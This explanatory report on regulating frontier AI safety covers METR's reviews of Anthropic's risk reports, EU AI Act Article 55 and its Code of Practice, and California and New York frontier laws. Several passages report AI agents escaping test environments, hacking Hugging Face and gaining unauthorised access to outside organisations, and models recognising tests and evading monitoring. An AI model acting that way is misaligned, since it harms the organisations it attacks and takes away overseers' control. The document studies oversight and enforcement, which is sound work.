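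By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases, a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes some measures that an outsider could test. The company trains its most capable models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An inspector could give the order and time the response, but could not check in the same way whether the model would try to escape if it found a way out.

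### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what happens when outsiders try to check such an argument. In it, Anthropic concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the argument on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide. Another is that they are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has not noticed. Anthropic supports that claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour.

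These sources of evidence are not fully independent. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in them, which depends partly on tests like the ones it runs now. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, both kinds of evidence are weaker.

On 20 October, METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's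 methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would suppose.

An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited stops holding as models improve, just as a test result stops holding when conditions change. A regulator who accepted such an argument in July would have to ask for a new one with every new model, and at some point the case for safety would depend on the safeguards that METR trusted less.

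Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on the internal version of the report, so they could find gaps in its reasoning but could not test the models or the monitoring themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but did neither.

Even reading the documents can expose errors, though. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February report on the risk that AI would automate research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the risk. It agreed with the report's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. PwC reported nothing comparable about Facebook's privacy programme.

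METR had far more access for its next assessment but could publish much less. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, drew on extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to a companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

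METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing but must rely on METR's account of what it contained. METR also reports that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them. A regulator with legal powers could demand the material, but would then have to interpret it too.

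## The EU's safety duties for general-purpose AI models

The European Commission has had the legal power to demand such material since 2 August 2026 under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It uses this power through a department called the AI Office. METR needed Anthropic's consent to see internal documents, but a developer that withholds a document from the Commission risks a fine.

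### Which models the duty covers

The Act's safety duties fall on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, as a large language model does. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. Engineers usually estimate six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Training a 200-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the threshold, while training a model half that size on the same text stays below it.

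The threshold is easy to apply, but it is based on the scale of training, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can try to persuade the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk.

*Article 55* of the Act gives these developers four duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attacking it to find weaknesses. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model and its computers adequately secure. The duties have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then.

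Roughly, a risk is systemic if it is specific to the most capable models, can spread widely, and could seriously affect the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk that a chatbot helps a murderer poison one victim would probably not meet this definition, but the risk that it helps users make chemical weapons would. The article sets no figure for acceptable risk and does not require developers to use any particular mitigation.

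### Powers and fines

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or remove it from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €40 billion could pay up to €1.2 billion. The corresponding ceiling for Article 25 of the GDPR is 2 per cent.

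Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer only for intentional or negligent breaches, so one dangerous answer from a model is not enough to justify a fine. But Article 101 also covers developers that withhold documents, mislead the Commission or refuse it access to a model. The Commission can prove those breaches much more easily than negligence, and a developer can commit them even if its model is safe.

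A developer can appeal to the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Until the court rules, it must pay the fine provisionally or provide a bank guarantee, whereas companies fined by Ireland's DPC keep their money until a court confirms the fine.

### The Code of Practice, from framework to release

Developers would have to guess how to comply with Article 55 from its text alone, so the Commission asked independent experts to draft a voluntary code. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. Bengio had co-written the proposal for guaranteed safe AI a year earlier.

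A developer starts with a safety framework, its written plan for assessing and limiting severe risks. The framework must set out how the developer will decide whether a risk is acceptable and when it expects its models to reach the next level of risk. The developer must review it at least every 12 months, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Next, the developer identifies the risks of a particular model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists four that every developer must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for any other risk that meets the Act's definition.

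For each of these four risks, the developer defines tiers of danger, mainly by what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. Under the Code, the developer decides what the tiers contain and so writes the criteria for judging its own model, much as Facebook's management wrote the statements that PwC checked.

Suppose a developer's top risk tier for chemical weapons covers any model that raises the share of beginners who can plan a synthesis by at least 20 percentage points. In a trial, 10 of 50 beginners succeed using only the internet, and 13 of another 50 succeed using the model as well. The difference is 6 points, but with groups this small, the true difference could be as high as 22 points at the 95 per cent confidence level, so the trial does not rule out the top tier. With 200 people in each group and the same success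 rates, the upper limit would fall to about 14 points. The Code requires a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty, but the developer chooses both the margin and the 20-point threshold.

Under the Code, a developer may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add mitigations or hold the model back. The Code lists eight examples of mitigations, including filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, blocking dangerous answers and limiting early access to vetted users. The list also includes techniques that provide quantitative safety guarantees, but the Code does not require developers to use them.

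Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a model report with its test results, mitigations and reasons for considering the risks acceptable. This comes close to a safety case. The developer must also describe what would invalidate those reasons. For example, if it argues that a model is safe because its abilities are limited, it must explain which new abilities would invalidate that argument.

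Independent outside evaluators must also test the model for each systemic risk. A developer does not need them if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. Who counts as qualified and independent is still under discussion. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on the question.

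The Code is most precise about incident reporting. The Act requires a report "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. By contrast, the drafters removed detail about the frameworks from the final version and put more weight on general principles, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*.

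### What a signature changes

More than two dozen companies have signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act, and the first list of signatories included no large Chinese developer. The duties in Article 55 apply to all of these companies whether or not they sign.

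Complying with the Code does not give a signatory a presumption of conformity, under which the authority must assume that a company has met the law until someone shows otherwise. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance, but only European harmonised standards create the presumption. Article 55 does the same. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) is therefore right to conclude that the Code "cannot discharge a duty". *Regulating AI Agents* states that compliance with the Code does create the presumption, but the Act does not support this.

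If the Commission thinks a signatory's filter is too weak, the signatory can cite the Code as evidence that it acted properly, but the Commission can still disagree. A developer that has not signed must persuade the Commission that its own methods are "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission warns in its guidelines that it may send such developers more requests for information. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

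Because the Code is voluntary, a developer that signs it but ignores part of it does not automatically break the law. The Commission would still have to find a breach of the Act itself, though the developer would have lost its easiest defence.

### How the duty differs from Article 25 of the GDPR

| | Article 25 GDPR | Article 55 and the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | The controller, which may have bought the software | The company that developed the model |
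| Main documents | Any that demonstrate compliance | Safety framework, model report, incident reports |
| Enforcer | National data protection authorities | The Commission |
| Inspection | Access to data, premises and equipment | Access to the model, including its source code |
| Standard of protection | "Appropriate" measures | "Acceptable" risk and "appropriate" mitigations |

The AI Act has the advantage in the first four rows. An inspector knows which documents a signatory should have and can compare its framework with what the company did. The developer also cannot argue that somebody else designed the model.

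The last row remains unresolved. If two developers set their top tiers at 10 and 40 percentage points, neither the Act nor the Code settles which of them accepts too much risk. *Regulating AI by Design*, a training text for data protection professionals, contrasts the GDPR, which lets controllers choose their measures, with the AI Act's technical requirements for the system or model. That contrast fits other parts of the Act better than Article 55, which mainly prescribes a process and lets the developer choose the measures.

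*From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, 2025), a Stanford student working paper, compares enforcement of the GDPR and the AI Act. Zhou attributes the GDPR's inconsistent decisions, inefficiency and weak deterrence to its reliance on national authorities. In one example, Meta argued that its contract with users entitled it to process their data for personalised advertising. The Irish DPC accepted this in a draft decision, but other authorities objected and the European Data Protection Board overruled the DPC, which then fined Meta €390 million. Zhou expects a central AI Office to do better for general-purpose models, but thinks the same problems may recur in the parts of the AI Act that national authorities enforce.

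She wrote before the AI Office had used its powers. A single enforcer avoids disputes between authorities, but no other authority can step in if it is slow. Italy's Garante could act against ChatGPT without waiting for anyone else, but no national authority could enforce Article 55 that way. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism in October of the pace and resourcing of the AI Office's work.

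### How one commitment became a checklist

Commitment 8 of the Code requires the developer to define clearly who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk, give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, covers only this commitment.

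The report focuses on the first of the three measures, which it identifies as most in need of clarification. It interprets the wording as a lawyer would, first by its ordinary meaning, then by the surrounding text, related law and the measure's purpose. It also applies two principles of EU law: a burden should be proportionate to its aim, and a rule should be read so that it has a real effect. It then compares the result with good practice in other safety-critical industries and derives priorities for developers from both. It ends with a detailed checklist for the measure on responsibilities.

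That measure divides responsibility into four roles: overseeing the company's handling of risk, owning particular risks, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and providing assurance, which means checking whether the whole arrangement works. A developer can use these roles to turn the instruction to "define clear responsibilities" into yes-or-no questions. For assurance, it could ask whether it has named someone, whether that person reports to the board rather than to the head of model training, and whether that person reviewed the model report before release.

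There is a good case for using a checklist. A developer can find out what it must do before anyone accuses it of a breach, which answers Wyndham's complaint about the FTC. An inspector can check the items before any harm occurs and can treat two companies alike, which the Belgian data protection authority failed to do in its election cases. Responsibilities also suit a checklist better than most subjects, because a company's own records can show whether a post exists and to whom its holder reports. If every developer has to fill the assurance role, someone inside each company has a duty to look for weaknesses that outsiders cannot see.

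A complete list could be mistaken for safety, since a developer could fill all four roles and still choose a tier that is far too high. A healthy risk culture is also harder to list than a reporting line, and the report gives a detailed checklist only for the allocation of responsibilities.

METR (2025) published a template for a safety framework, based mainly on the Code, with sample wording and blanks to fill in. Its headings include risk acceptance, when the developer expects its models to reach higher risk tiers, and how effective its mitigations are. METR notes that the template may not fully follow the Code and does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. Developers could use the template to check that they had left nothing out, but they could also fill in the blanks without testing anything.

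### High-risk systems and technical standards

The AI Act sets separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software used to select job applicants, to decide who gets credit or as a safety component in a medical device. Their makers must, among other things, manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs, allow human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy.

These requirements are also open-ended, but the Act relies on technical standards to make them precise. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard and, if the result is satisfactory, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to conform to the requirements that the standard covers.

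Suppose a standard required makers of hiring software to measure its error rates separately for men and women on at least 5,000 applications, and set a maximum difference between the two rates. A company that passed would know it had met the standard, and an authority could repeat the test. The two experts in Judge Tjoflat's story would have much less to argue about. But if the standard only required the company to choose a suitable test and justify the choice, the company could gain the presumption by following that process, without having to achieve a particular result.

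The standards were late, and in 2026 the EU postponed the rules for most high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. National authorities will do most of the enforcement, but by March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for it. The postponement did not change the duties in Article 55, for which the EU has yet to publish a harmonised standard.

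### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies and that some concerned copyright. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

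The safety questions covered security, independent outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). This had become urgent over the summer, after an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

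Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests and was assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission has not yet fined a developer or restricted a model under Article 55.

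The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it may still apply here because an agent that escapes from a closed test is not part of a planned real-world trial.

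The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares (2026) for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Article 55 partly supports this because it mentions risks from the "development" of a model, but a company could reply that the word refers to further development after release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, said that experts have not yet agreed on what the AI Office can do about a model before its release.

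The AI Office may find it easier to prove that a company failed to file a report than to prove that its risk assessment was inadequate. In May, OpenAI's models escaped from another test and interacted with RubyGems, which distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report the Act required. If the reporting duty covered the incident, the Office does not need to decide how strong OpenAI's containment should have been to find a breach. But the incident happened before the power to fine took effect, so OpenAI could argue that a penalty would be retroactive.

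Other evidence comes largely from the companies themselves. Several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU, in an open letter that Uuk summarised, to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that even an order against one model could achieve little, because the developer could say it had shut that model down and moved to another. He wants regulators to clarify which measures they could require, such as cutting models off from the internet until the developer has fixed a safety problem.

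## Duties in California and New York to publish a safety plan and follow it

California and New York require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Unlike the EU's AI Act, neither law requires developers to reduce risk to an acceptable level. California adopted this approach after its governor vetoed a bill that would have set a standard of care.

### Reasonable care and the 2024 veto

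State senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from causes such as a biological weapon or an attack on the power grid. They would also have needed a written safety protocol, a way to shut the model down fully and a yearly outside audit. If a breach caused harm or an imminent threat to the public, the state's attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training.

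Supporters, including Bengio and Russell, considered this a modest demand. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence cases, so a developer might well owe it anyway if a victim sued. The bill would have stated the duty in advance and let the state act on a threat before anyone was hurt. It would also have told courts to consider, among other things, the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it and how it compared with competitors' protocols. A developer that skipped a test that all its competitors ran would have had trouble defending itself.

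OpenAI, Meta and many investors opposed the bill. Opponents objected that nobody knew what reasonable care required for such a new technology. Under a cost-benefit test like the one in the Wyndham case, a $20 million safeguard against a $1 billion disaster is worth buying if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than two percentage points. Hotels can estimate such a reduction from past break-ins, but AI developers have no past catastrophes to use. Opponents also feared that companies would stop publishing their models' parameters, because a developer cannot control what others do with a downloaded model.

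Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because of its scope. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their final report strongly emphasized transparency and reporting, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, and Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to match.

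### What the two laws require

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), has applied since 1 January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's. A model with a trillion parameters would pass that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties.

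These large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks, what safeguards they apply, how they use outside testers and how they protect a model from theft. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law does not limit how high that risk may be. With each new model, the developer must also publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. For models it uses only internally, the developer sends its assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and they stay confidential.

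New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, which would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to replace most of its text, including the ban, with wording close to California's.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) |
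|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must publish a framework | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model above 10^26 operations | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office that receives the reports |

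The National Law Review gives the California deadlines and notes that private individuals cannot sue under SB 53. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the New York fines. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.0025 per cent of that revenue, whereas the AI Act would allow a fine of 3 per cent.

Late amendments weakened SB 53, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors and excused false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that New York similarly counts loss of control over a model if it causes death or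 bodily injury. If an agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers, its developer may therefore not have to report a loss of control, although SB 53 separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its own developer.

New York is still building the office that will receive the reports. The office got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

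### Proving that a developer broke its word

Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside testers will spend at least 20 days on every new model before release. A state lawyer can ask for the contract and the testers' timesheets. If the timesheets show only 12 days, the lawyer can show that the developer broke its promise without an AI expert or a theory of how safe the model should have been. The FTC similarly compared Facebook's promises with its conduct when it accused the company of misleading its users.

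However, the developer chose the number, and 20 days may be far too few. A developer that keeps a weak promise still complies with the law. It also doesn't have to promise a number. If it writes in next year's framework only that outsiders will test each model "as appropriate", the state will have to prove that 12 days was inappropriate, and both sides will need experts again. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to remove the specific commitments that make the law easy to enforce.

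The first public accusation under SB 53 shows that a dispute about whether a developer kept its promise can quickly become a dispute about safety. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. OpenAI conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" on this point and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it released with the model.

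OpenAI explained what its standard meant on the same day it had to meet it. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a California judge might do the same here, but SB 53 does not require the judge to. Even on OpenAI's reading, someone would have to decide how independently the model could work. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure that and relied on substitute tests and its staff's judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of autonomous work. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no penalty has followed.

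Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the episode embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and does not lie about it.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic made such a change in the same month. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training or hold back a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 version no longer commits Anthropic to do this regardless of what competitors do.

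The company argued that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. It replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish safety goals and regular risk reports, some with outside review. METR examined the company's reasoning as part of such a review.

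Critics thought Anthropic was abandoning a promise just when keeping it might become expensive. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November 2026 called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the February decision. The company's argument about competitors has some force, but a promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping would hurt its business, and competitors were already racing when it made the commitment in 2023.

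SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time without the state's approval, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic had also written a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so California probably could not have enforced the commitment to pause even while it stood. Under SB 1047, a court could have asked whether continuing without a pause was reasonable, whatever the company's policy said at the time. But the court would also have compared Anthropic with its competitors, which would have helped Anthropic if none of them had promised to pause.

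### California's lawsuit and the FTC's subpoenas

California's first major case against a developer followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In August, OpenAI asked the state to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack, then served a subpoena (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and sued in mid-November.

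The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. The unfair competition law also covers conduct that another statute makes unlawful, so a suit under it can be based partly on a breach of SB 53. But the Attorney General can seek a remedy under the older laws without showing that OpenAI failed to follow its framework.

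Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it. He says the company removes safeguards from its models during experiments, and that it missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had left the test environment. He also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigators (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

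The complaint makes two kinds of claim. The first is that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight, which a court can test against the company's monitoring logs. The second is that OpenAI endangered the public by testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. This claim is much closer to SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, and the court would have to decide how strong the containment should have been. No court has ruled on either claim yet. If Bonta wins an injunction, an order to contain models "adequately" would be open to the objection that defeated the FTC in LabMD.

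The FTC has begun its own inquiry. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) noted reports at the start of October that the agency was likely to escalate it. Later that month the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

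The FTC's power over deceptive practices covers any public promise, even one that a company calls voluntary, so it could cover statements that a developer leaves out of its SB 53 framework. But the FTC must show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices, and few people read a developer's safety framework before choosing its chatbot. An unfairness charge would have to meet the same injury test as in the Wyndham case. The FTC has not yet accused either company of a violation.

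### Evidence that may not survive

The laws of California, New York and Illinois require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep (LaRoche, 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*).

To reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face, an investigator would want the agents' full transcripts, the network logs, the exact version of each model and the settings of the test environment. A company that retrains a model every few weeks and deletes old logs to save space could lose all of these without meaning to hide anything. The patient in *I v Finland* lost her evidence in much the same way. American air safety rules address this problem by requiring an airline to preserve the wreckage and the flight recorders after an accident. Developers have a general legal duty to keep evidence once they can foresee a lawsuit, but that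 duty may arise too late for logs that the company deletes after a week.

New York exempts incident reports from its public records law, so outsiders cannot compare what companies tell different states, and patterns are harder to notice. Keshav Narayan suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) that states exchange the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

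Illinois has gone further on outside checks with SB 315, which takes effect in 2027 and requires an annual independent audit. California's legislature passed two bills in August 2026, one on independent verification organisations and one to create a state register of AI auditors. Audits could help if the auditors test the safeguards directly, but PwC's assessments of Facebook show the risk of auditing a company's own statements instead.

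### Powers to test and stop a model

A committee of British MPs wants the government to set the standard itself. The UK has no law on the safety of the most capable models, and its AI Security Institute tests them only with the developers' consent. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps. The committee wants the government to define which harms and risks are acceptable and to have a legal right of access to models. It also calls for independent verification of developers' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, and a power to restrict or halt a model. One approach it considers is a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

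Under such a system, a developer could not lower the standard by editing its own framework. If Parliament set the limit for a chemical weapons risk, the two developers who chose thresholds of 10 and 40 percentage points would have to meet the same limit. Someone would still need to know how to measure the risk, and the committee accepts that the government first has to bring together people with the right skills.

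In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It complained that developers pass liability on to the businesses that use their models, which are often less able to prevent the harm. Later that month, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told the business committee only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed four principles, including human control and independent verification by experts who might work inside the laboratories. He offered them as the start of a conversation about global rules and did not announce a bill, according to the transcript that the business committee's chair, Byrne (2026), published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

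California is considering similar powers. On the day the British report appeared, Newsom released recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing during training and before release, and authority to order a dangerous model shut down immediately in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, objected to letting developers "grade their own safety" and promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

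There are good reasons to be cautious about a power to stop a model. The official who uses it may have only hours to decide on evidence as ambiguous as what METR saw at Anthropic, and a mistaken order could cut off hospitals and businesses that depend on the model. Each additional person with access to a model's parameters is also someone a thief could steal them from. A British order would have limited reach, because most leading developers are based in the United States or China, and no government can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Industry would probably resist too, since the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed even SB 53, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

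These objections are reasons to make the power narrow and have a court review its use quickly. They do not show that a state can do without the power, because a $1 million fine after the event would not stop a model that was already causing harm.

### Proposals in Congress

No US federal law sets safety duties for these models. President Trump has instead laid out a self-regulatory framework, which companies began working to adopt in the autumn of 2026, as Duball reported.

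*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a stricter system that borrows from nuclear power and banking. Within six months, federal agencies would publish a common scale of hazard levels with required safeguards for each, similar to the biosafety levels that laboratories follow when handling germs. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, which would face penalties for hiding known risks. This would answer the main objection to SB 53, because the developer would no longer define the danger or choose the safeguards. It would also require the agencies to agree in six months on measurements that researchers still dispute.

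Politico published a draft bill on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic had written and been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, the people who evaluate models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

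That condition would protect developers from a hasty or political order, but it would put the burden of proof on the government, which has less information than the developer. METR could not confidently rule out misalignment in Anthropic's models, but it could not have shown that a catastrophe was imminent either. In such a case, the government would fail to meet its burden and the developer could release the model. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

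## Lawsuits over the design of chatbots

Private individuals cannot sue under SB 53, but people who say a chatbot has harmed them can sue its developer under product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay when a defective product injures someone. Courts enforce a design duty after the harm by comparing the product's design with another that the maker could have chosen, or with what users expected. The claimant therefore does not have to prove that the product was unsafe in general.

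### Two tests for a defective design

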